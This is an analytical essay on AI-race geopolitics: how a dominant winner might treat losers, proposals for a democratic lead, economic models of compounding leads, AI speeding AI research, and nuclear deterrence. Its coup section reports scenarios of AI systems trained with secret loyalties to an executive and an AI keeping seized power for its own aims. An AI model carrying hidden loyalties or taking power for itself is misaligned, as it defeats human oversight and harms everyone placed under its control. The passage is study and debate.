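How much a winner would actually give depends on how much it cares about the losers and how much it still wants for itself. Suppose it gives away a share *g* of its income and values the losers' satisfaction *w* times as much as its own. For most people, an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. A common way to represent this is to let satisfaction rise with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The winner then chooses *g* to make this as large as possible:

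ln(1 − g) + w ln(g)

The winner's best choice is to give away a share *g* = *w* / (1 + *w*), where *w* is how much it cares about the losers relative to itself. A winner that cares one hundredth as much about the losers as about itself gives away about 1%. After 100-fold growth, that is about as much as the entire world economy produced before.

The result is very different for a winner like the paper-clip machine, which wants the last unit of resources as much as the first. It maximises (1 − *g*) + *wg*, so it gives nothing unless it cares more about the losers than about its own aim (*w* > 1). Growth doesn't make it more generous, because giving away 1% of its resources always means making 1% fewer paper clips.

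Even a winner with ordinary human tastes might be ungenerous in the first few years. After one doubling, matching the old world economy would take half the winner's income, and people who lost their livelihoods that year could not wait six years for help. Growth also doesn't create more land. If machines and solar panels filled the winner's own territory, leaving half the Earth's land to others might mean giving up a lot of production. That loss would shrink again once the winner could build in space.

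### Why a rich winner might still be harsh

Some winners would place a negative value on the losers' success. For example, a government that mainly wants to be richer than its rivals gains nothing by making everyone rich, because doubling the losers' income halves its relative advantage. Territorial disputes, such as the one between Beijing and Taipei over Taiwan, are hard to settle with money because economic growth does not create more of the disputed land. Ideology can also rule out generosity if the winner believes that tolerating the losers' religion or system of government is wrong regardless of the benefits.

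Even a kind winner may fear that sharing its technology will help the losers recover. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from it for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. An AI that can design medicines might also help design weapons. The winner could therefore give the losers food, medicine and electricity but keep advanced chips and the best models to itself. The losers might live well, but they would have no means to bargain or catch up, so the inequality would still be severe.

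Shulman expected most leading powers to begin in roughly this way, with a plan to disarm others, stop them from developing similar technology, and kill only as much as that required. He also worried about how they would later divide the future's resources. He would not be surprised if the top ten thousand members of North Korea's ruling party kept everything for a millionfold gain rather than sharing equally with everyone. A group that took power for noble reasons could drift towards the same choice.

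A partial answer to this is that the winners would lose little by being generous. The ten thousand could give away half of what they own and still have about 500,000 times an equal share. But the economist James Miller, another contributor to the exchange, described a case in which even normal people might never have enough. He imagined ten people on an island with a limited supply of food, where each could live longest by killing the rest. If the universe has a limited supply of usable energy and people can live for as long as they have some, giving away half their energy might halve their lives. A selfish person could then be as insatiable as the paper-clip machine, unless they valued other people's company enough to give up some of that time.

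The losers have some reason for hope if the winner has human tastes, a secure position and a little goodwill. They have much less if the winner is frightened or hostile, so who wins matters a great deal.

### Democracies should win and then share

In 2008, Shulman imagined a state that would use its uploads to disarm dictatorships. It might be run by social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians who feared the alternatives, and it could also prevent a destructive scramble for space. Other countries would lose the means to resist but gain protection from tyrants and from one another. Shulman was not recommending this outcome. He said an unstable race for a winner-take-all technology could end well only if countries agreed to treaties with inspections or trusted the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties.

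Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about treaties. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 monograph *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would let a dictator police a country with perfectly obedient robots and impose his will abroad. He therefore wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He argues that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would also leave time to slow down if the technology became dangerous.

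Aschenbrenner would model the treatment of the losers on the bargain that the United States helped create for nuclear technology. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with peaceful uses, and American military power backed the deal. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the losers would get many of the benefits but not the means to challenge the leader.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" along similar lines. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same deal.

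His company's version, Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), is less specific about sharing. It recommends closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, which Anthropic thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubled every four months, a lead of that length would make the best American models 8 to 64 times as capable as the best Chinese ones. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, American AI supports the world economy, democracies set the rules, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on trade, strategic competition and AI governance.

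Most countries could buy American AI in this scenario. China would be invited to discuss safety, and Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and respects the Chinese people. But it does not promise to share the gains with China, and it says democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Amodei's earlier offer to a defeated rival was more generous, at least on paper. Anthropic, which sells AI, and Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment firm focused on AGI, both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

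The best argument for a democratic winner is that elections, courts and a free press can correct a government's mistakes. Aschenbrenner says he prefers a system that lets different values flourish because he does not know what the right values are. He also admits that anyone would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition.

Democracy does much less for people abroad, who cannot vote in the winner's elections. Shulman observed that states spend very little on foreigners, and he expected states to give unclaimed resources to their own citizens or leaders. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about a third of one percent of their national income in official aid. The same share of an economy 100 times the size of today's would equal about a third of current world output, so aid could become enormous even if donors were no more generous. But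 a country that gives aid can also reduce it, and recipients would be in a weak position to object.

American technology also might not spread American values. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points to the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control and China turned into a tool for surveillance and censorship. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, thinks the United States needs to decide what democratic AI should do and work to spread it, because a technical lead alone won't spread it.

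The nuclear bargain is weaker evidence than it first appears that a winner would share its technology, because the United States made its offer while it had a rival. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years and had ended by the time President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Drexel describes the offer as a public relations victory that forced the Soviet Union into costly competition to build reactors abroad. An AI winner without a rival would have less reason to share.

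Chinese leaders also have to consider what would happen to them personally. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner saying in an interview that the stakes included the Chinese Communist Party's survival. Party leaders might reject a deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer if they expected it to end their rule. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this kind of talk makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Hanson had given a similar warning about talk of total war.

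### A seizure of power inside the winning country

A democracy that wins the race might not remain a democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

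They describe three ways this might happen. In the first, a head of state insists that military robots obey his orders, and the government deploys them in a hurry because tensions with a rival are rising. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so some of the robots obey illegal orders. In the second, the chief executive of an AI company has its AI workers give the next generation of systems a secret loyalty to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until the armed forces buy systems that have it.

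In the third, a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control many of the robots, since some past coups needed only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Forethought estimates that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of its AI by 2030, doing the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

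All three routes require much better AI than existed when the report appeared, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. But if the winning country already dominated the world, a successful coup there might put people abroad under the control of a ruler whom even that country's own citizens had not chosen. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him, so they would not be safe either.

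The obvious defence is to prevent any one person from controlling the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent groups check them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several companies. They also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many, though not all, of these protections, and that a secret loyalty might be very hard to find. But they think even powerful people have a reason to support such rules now, while none of them knows who would end up in control.

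These defences conflict with some plans for winning the race. In his summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. A single secret project might better protect its discoveries from China, but it would also give a few officials the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Forethought advises governments not to centralise development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other dangers. A country could partly avoid this conflict by letting its courts, legislature and several domestic companies check a system without giving it to foreigners, though each additional person with access would increase the risk of a leak.

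A coup could also give power to an AI that the coup's leaders only thought they controlled. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because they can't easily use humans to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, it may keep the power for itself.

### Promises made before victory

Even a sincere promise to share may not be believable. Before the race ends, the leader has a reason to offer its rivals a share, since they might then stop competing or at least not attack. After it wins, keeping the promise would cost it money and gain it nothing that it could not take by force. Shulman noticed that investors would face the same problem. A company could borrow money for an intelligence explosion at extremely high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it repay, and its creditors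 would have to rely on its honour.

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, and the leader offers it 30% of the prize to drop out. If the rival values the prize in proportion to its size and gets nothing by losing, it should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise. If continuing the race also carries a 50% chance of a disaster that ruins the prize, and dropping out removes that danger, competing is worth only 10% of the prize. The rival should then accept if it thinks the leader is more than one-third likely to keep its promise. Promises can therefore be useful even when doubtful, but mostly to rivals who fear the race itself.

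Aschenbrenner's reason for distrusting treaties also counts against his own proposal. He thinks a safety treaty between Washington and Beijing would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it and win the race. But the winner would be at least as tempted to break its promises, and nobody would be able to punish it. Even if a democracy is more likely than the Chinese Communist Party to keep its word, as he could answer, Chinese leaders would have to believe that, and the promise would have to survive changes of government in the winning country.

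A developer could build the promise into its AI and let rivals check it through the source-code inspections that Yudkowsky mentioned to Hanson. Rivals would then not need to trust the winner's character, because the AI would keep the agreement even if its owners changed their minds. But this works only if the inspectors can tell what the AI will do. The code that runs a modern AI model reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers set during training. Researchers cannot yet reliably work out an AI's aims from those numbers.

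The leader could instead compensate rivals in part before it wins, by giving them their own computing power, a veto over how the most powerful systems are used, or a share in the company that they could sell immediately. Rivals would find chips in their own data centres more convincing than a promise of future income, since the winner would have to seize the chips to break the deal. But chips would also help rivals catch up, which is why supporters of a democratic lead want to keep the best ones away from China.

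## Do early leads grow or fade? A model and the measured gaps

A rival's own chips protect it only if it can use them to catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026), Tobias Sytsma of RAND models when a follower can do this and when an early lead grows out of reach. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. The term refers to what the leader could do with its wealth, not its intentions. Sytsma adds that such an advantage doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

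### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** (how good each side's AI is) | Experience from running AI at scale, and possibly AI that improves AI | Copying, and the follower's own research |
| **Deployment** (how much work AI does in each economy) | Better AI, which is worth using for more tasks | The leader runs out of new uses, the follower adopts similar systems, or hardware runs short |
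| **Hardware** (chips, data centres and electricity) | Investment paid for out of higher income | The follower builds its own |

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a human can and that its owners keep it under control. The leader has a head start of three months to two years. After that, its outside advantages fade, and the feedback between the gaps determines whether its lead grows or shrinks.

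In the simplest case there is plenty of hardware and the technology gap doesn't feed itself. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap, both measured as the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so that zero means equality. They change each year by:

change in x = βz − ax

change in z = ρx − bz

Here β is how much the leader learns from deployment, ρ is how much deployment increases with better technology, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps would fade on their own. A short calculation shows whether the lead grows.

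1. The technology gap holds steady when learning exactly offsets fading, so βz = ax, which gives x = βz/a.
2. Putting this into the second equation, the deployment gap changes by (βρ/a − b)z.
3. That is positive, and the lead widens, if **βρ > ab**.

A lead can therefore grow even though each gap would shrink if left alone. Sytsma illustrates this with two imaginary scenarios. In his "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both fade rates are 0.25. The feedback is 0.005, which is less than the fade product of 0.0625, so the lead fades, and a four-fold gap would shrink to two-fold in roughly four years. In his "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9 and both fade rates are 0.2. The feedback is 0.81, which is more than the fade product of 0.04, so the lead grows, and a two-fold gap would become four-fold in about a year and sixteen-fold a year later.

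The leader couldn't keep up that pace for long because it would run short of hardware. Its learning would then depend on the hardware gap, which grows with the leader's extra income. If μ is how strongly income raises hardware investment and *c* is the rate at which a hardware lead fades, the test becomes βμ > a(c − μ). The flywheel still meets this test when investment adjusts quickly, with 0.09 on the left and 0.02 on the right, but the logarithm of the gap now takes four and a half years to double instead of one. Even this result requires a μ of 0.1, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation of about 10% of national income.

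His "stable gap" scenario shows that a hardware shortage can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. By the first test, the lead should widen (0.08 against 0.0225). Once hardware runs short, the lead fades (0.01 against 0.015), but so slowly that its logarithm would take about 32 years to halve.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks are, so Sytsma drew their strengths at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and speed of investment. He counted how often the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead. It could then spend a tenth of one year's income on hardware, and the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match it.

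| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

Making the head start eight times as long makes a 100-fold gap more common but barely changes how often the gap closes. In this model, the feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the length of the head start mostly determines how soon the gap becomes extreme.

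The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the setting, count as diverging, but their gaps stayed below 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, a gap that most countries would find tolerable. "Diverging" can therefore mean anything from a modest difference in income to near-total dominance.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

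The most important number in the model is how strongly the technology gap feeds back on itself. Rivals copy faster than the leader pulls away if the number is negative, but if it is positive, a bigger lead grows faster, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. He drew the number uniformly at random from −0.3 to 0.5, so he assumed an intelligence explosion from the start in about 62% of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps.

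Under the model's tests, no run with positive technology feedback can converge. So if the draws fell evenly across the range, the totals divide roughly as follows.

| Technology feedback | Runs | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (an intelligence explosion) | 2,500 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Negative | 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |

Weighting these rows for a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion gives a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases instead of half. Even that wouldn't be a forecast, because Sytsma also drew β and ρ evenly from between 0 and 1, and he says they have no empirical precedent. At middling fade rates, about 85% of such pairs pass the first test for a widening lead, so hardware shortages must explain many of the runs in which the gap closed.

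The upper limit of 0.5 is also weaker than it looks. Sytsma took it from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. He assumed a four-fold speed-up, with half of software progress mattering for the quality of AI and a quarter of the extra progress staying out of rivals' reach. Software progress now adds about 1.4 a year to the logarithm of efficiency, so he calculated:

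0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The quarter is a guess about copying, which is the point in dispute. If followers could copy all but a tenth of the extra progress, the answer would be 0.21. The calculation also gives a difference between two growth rates, but the model multiplies that number by the size of the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports.

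Nothing in the model stops a runaway lead from growing. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, which seems plausible because they would have more to copy, some of the unlimited gaps would settle at a very large but finite size.

I would still keep one result.

In 82 runs, the leader became 100 times as rich even though rivals were copying its technology faster than it could extend its lead. In 80 of those runs, this happened mainly because the leader invested its extra income in hardware. A country could therefore become poorer relative to the leader for decades even if its AI was always almost as good.

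### When the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after falling well behind. He took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and reran them from the point where the leader first had five times the follower's income, letting the follower respond. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, which slows the leader's research and data-centre construction. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

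| Follower's response | Avoids a 100-fold gap, intelligence explosion | Avoids a 100-fold gap, no intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by about a year in an intelligence explosion and by about seven years otherwise. In an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevents the gap in about a quarter of cases if the follower starts early enough. Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap through an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some explosions produce the gap in only three years.

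The contrast between the two columns depends heavily on the strength he gave the policies. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from a technology feedback that can be as high as 0.5, so in most runs the feedback stays positive and the lead keeps growing. A harsher policy would do better. The right-hand column also covers only about 80 runs. Today the United States, the current leader, restricts its rival's access to chips, so a follower might not have the tools that the model gives it.

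### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Its estimates are the best public measure of how far ahead the leaders are. Several of these estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Comparison | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the best closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points on the index) |
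| The same comparison, earlier estimate | 3 months (7 points) |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models at reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |

The figures for cybersecurity and furniture come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the earlier estimate comes from another Epoch AI page. Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. But the lead has shifted between American companies, and OpenAI and Google have each spent months behind a competitor.

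Lags in months are less exact than they look. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier leader's. If the best model scores 150 in January and 158 in May, and a rival reaches 154 in June, the rival is five months behind the January model but one month behind the May model. Epoch's own numbers allow for such differences. The best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take more than six months, not four.

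Public tests may also flatter the followers. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight, close to its results for cybersecurity and furniture. (Some private testers run open models through outside companies whose versions may work less well, which would exaggerate the gap.)

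Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds instead that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. The difference in scores could be small even with a lag of several months, because models that score about the same on ordinary tasks can differ a good deal on the hardest ones, which matter more for judging who could dominate whom.

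If capability doubles every four months, a leader four to eight months ahead is two to four times as capable as its rival. The largest lag for Chinese models, 14 months, would make the leader about 11 times as capable. These are real advantages, but they haven't clearly grown. Epoch's estimates of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, which is too small a change to count as a trend, especially since the two estimates cover different periods.

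None of these comparisons includes models that a company uses but has not released. Companies sometimes delay release deliberately, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If a developer uses a new model for three months before selling it, its lead over a rival that has only public models is three months longer than the tests suggest. Its lead over a company that also holds models back may be no longer than the tests suggest.

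Hardware is more unequally distributed than software. By Kahl's figures, American firms hold about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms. But they must keep buying hardware to keep that lead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a group that owned 70% of it and bought nothing more would own about 21% a year later. This favours whoever can keep paying, and that advantage causes most of Sytsma's 100-fold gaps that arise without an intelligence explosion.

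### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, try to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. They do this by tracing how an improvement in AI feeds back into further progress.

1. Researchers make AI training 1% more efficient.
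2. With the same computing power, the next model scores about 0.065 points higher on Epoch's index.
3. If each extra point makes research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%.
4. A 1% rise in research effort eventually makes training another 1% more efficient, and the loop repeats at full strength.

Each round is bigger than the last if a point is worth more than 15%, and the effect dies away if it is worth less. The value in step 2 comes from the past relationship between computing power and scores. Step 4 assumes that training has become three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled.

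To estimate how much each point raises engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the earlier model's time found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Each round of the loop would then be about 0.59 times as large as the one before, so the effect of an outside improvement would level off at 2.4 times its original size. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, this corresponds to a *k* of about 0.6.

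The four-fold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because people judge their own productivity poorly and research needs computing power as well as labour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4% per point.

But an average would not show a recent rise in the value of a point. If the whole four-fold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising.

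The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient, and putting each into its formula, with everything else unchanged, gives quite different thresholds.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold (the authors' choice) | Initial training | 15% |
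| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. With a more conservative 4%, none of the rows gives that result. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but this depends on discounting what Anthropic's engineers say about themselves.

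Other signs suggest that AI is helping more with AI development. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic tested whether its models made better research decisions than human researchers had. Claude models released in 2025 did so half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, the reports they publish about new models, AI generally does better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but it still fails at most complicated debugging. Anthropic also says its engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though adding code doesn't necessarily make a program better.

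Almost all of this data comes from companies that sell AI, and much of it measures usage. A company might use 100 times as much AI because AI has become very useful, or because it has become cheap and everyone is trying it.

### Why a burst of progress might stop

An acceleration could also run out quickly if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if AI makes that process infinitely efficient, training still needs 50 units. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until somebody improved the other process.

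Computing power may be the tightest limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A million AI researchers with excellent ideas would have to queue for the same chips. Some improvements in training also help only very large models, so developers that stopped buying chips would gain less from each new idea. A lack of good training data might have the same effect.

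AI may also improve at narrow tasks before it improves at everything else. Programs can check whether code runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI can practise such work endlessly. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in these tasks than across the whole economy. A company could then pull far ahead in mathematics and software without becoming much richer than its rivals. The company might still become dangerous to them, because breaking into computers is largely a software problem.

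Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, METR asked specialists and forecasters with good records how likely it was that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI might not cause a self-sustaining acceleration if each new improvement were much harder to find than the last.

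### Faster progress with a shrinking lead

Even if AI does speed up research, the leader may not pull away, because its discoveries may speed up everyone else's research too. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the process with a number that works like Yudkowsky's *k*. This number is the boost an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and improvements build on one another if it is above 1.

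His equations also cover several developers that learn from one another. For two identical companies that benefit from improvements without delay, let *k* be how strongly a company's improvements contribute to its own research, and *s* how strongly they contribute to its rival's. Adding the two companies' equations shows that their combined progress amplifies itself if *k* + *s* is above 1, and subtracting one from the other shows that one company's lead grows only if *k* − *s* is above 1.

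| *k* | *s* | Joint progress (k + s) | Lead (k − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1, amplifies itself | 0.3, lead fades |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6, amplifies itself | 0.8, lead fades |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3, amplifies itself | 1.1, lead grows |

In the second row, each company could sustain an intelligence explosion alone, yet they draw level because each learns so much from the other. Yudkowsky could therefore have been right that AI would improve itself rapidly, and Hanson that no project would get away from the rest. The last two rows differ in secrecy, which lowers *s*.

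Burtsev illustrates the same effect with three imaginary groups of developers. When laboratories share little, the leader slowly pulls ahead, and getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes about six years. When they share a lot, it takes under three years, even though no laboratory could sustain the process on its own. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast.

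The time needed to build each new generation also limits how fast a lead can grow. In Burtsev's model, if the feedback number is 1.1 and improvements take six months to reach the next generation, an advantage can double no faster than every 3.6 years, however many researchers or chips the developer adds. With a feedback number of 1.5, it could double in about ten months. So a lead that had just begun to compound would be hard to tell from an ordinary one.

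### Readings that would show a lead compounding

Rapid progress alone would not be evidence, because a developer can also get it by buying more chips. The following measurements would say more.

| Measurement | Ordinary lead | Compounding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in index points, on private tests | Stays level or shrinks over several generations | Widens with each generation, although followers' spending keeps pace |
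| Company in first place | Changes often | Stays the same, by a growing margin |
| Research gain from each extra point | Well below 15% | Rises past 15%, or past a better estimate of the threshold |
| Time between a model's first use inside the company and its release | Short and steady | Grows, so rivals cannot use or distil the best models |
| Leader's share of computing power | Falls as others build | Rises, paid for by income from AI |

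The gap in points is a better guide than the lag in months, because the same lag means a bigger gap when progress is faster. The last row matters even if all the others look reassuring, because in Sytsma's model a leader can become dominant through hardware while its technology spreads freely.

Outsiders can already follow the first two rows fairly well, but only the companies have the data for the third. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial in which some research teams get a newer model than others, and they want companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and running AI. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little without more chips, so would adding millions of AI researchers, and the lead would go to whoever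 could buy the most chips.

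## Could a leader overpower a nuclear-armed rival?

A country that kept buying more chips than anyone else might become a hundred times as rich as its rival and still be unable to control it. In a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. At most a few hundred people live there, with Stone Age tools, and they have responded violently to most attempts at contact. He concludes that even an enormous technological advantage may not let a country impose its will "at an acceptable moral cost".

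A modern army could kill everyone on North Sentinel in an afternoon, and the islanders are safe because nobody with such an army wants to. A less scrupulous leader would accept more harm, but a rival with nuclear weapons can make conquest ruinous even for a leader with no scruples.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

In Perry World House's 2025 collection on the AGI race, published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the weaker side in a crisis between nuclear powers can win if it cares more about the outcome. Before nuclear weapons, an invader had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities, so the bigger economy usually had the advantage. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares past wars between major powers to wrestling,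 where size and strength count most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war.

To escape this situation, a leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AI would make either possible. He refuses to argue about an AI that can do anything physics allows, because no policy could protect against it and nobody could safely trust their own government with it. He says that even a very good AI has limits. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out.

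**Finding and destroying the weapons.** AI could combine information from many sensors to track submarines and mobile launchers. But the attacker would also need thousands of machines and people to do their jobs correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could make the search harder by using decoys or moving its weapons. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States in Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. AI may help the rival hide its weapons as much as it helps the attacker find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

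**Missile defence.** Better tracking would help defenders shoot down missiles, but attackers can send more of them, add decoys, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. They can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence would encourage other countries to smuggle weapons in.

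He considers the first strike and the defence separately, but a leader could combine them. Suppose a rival has 200 launchers with one missile each, and what happens to one doesn't affect the others.

| Launchers destroyed in the first strike | Surviving missiles intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | None | 2 | 13% |
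| 95% | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |

Two imperfect systems therefore work much better together than either does alone. But even in the last row, the leader has an 18% chance of losing at least one city, and could not test these percentages in advance. An undiscovered fault might also make many parts of the attack fail together. If the rival built another 200 launchers, the chance that no missile arrived would drop from 82% to 67%.

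**Cyber operations.** An AI that broke into a rival's command network might stop it from ordering a launch. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. The rival could isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and use random code tables printed on paper. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems, though he suspects the world would then have worse problems. He adds that armies that fear hidden intrusions may trust their own equipment less and become more reluctant to attack. That fear restrains both sides only if they have similar abilities. A country with much better AI might blind its rival's conventional forces, at least for a while.

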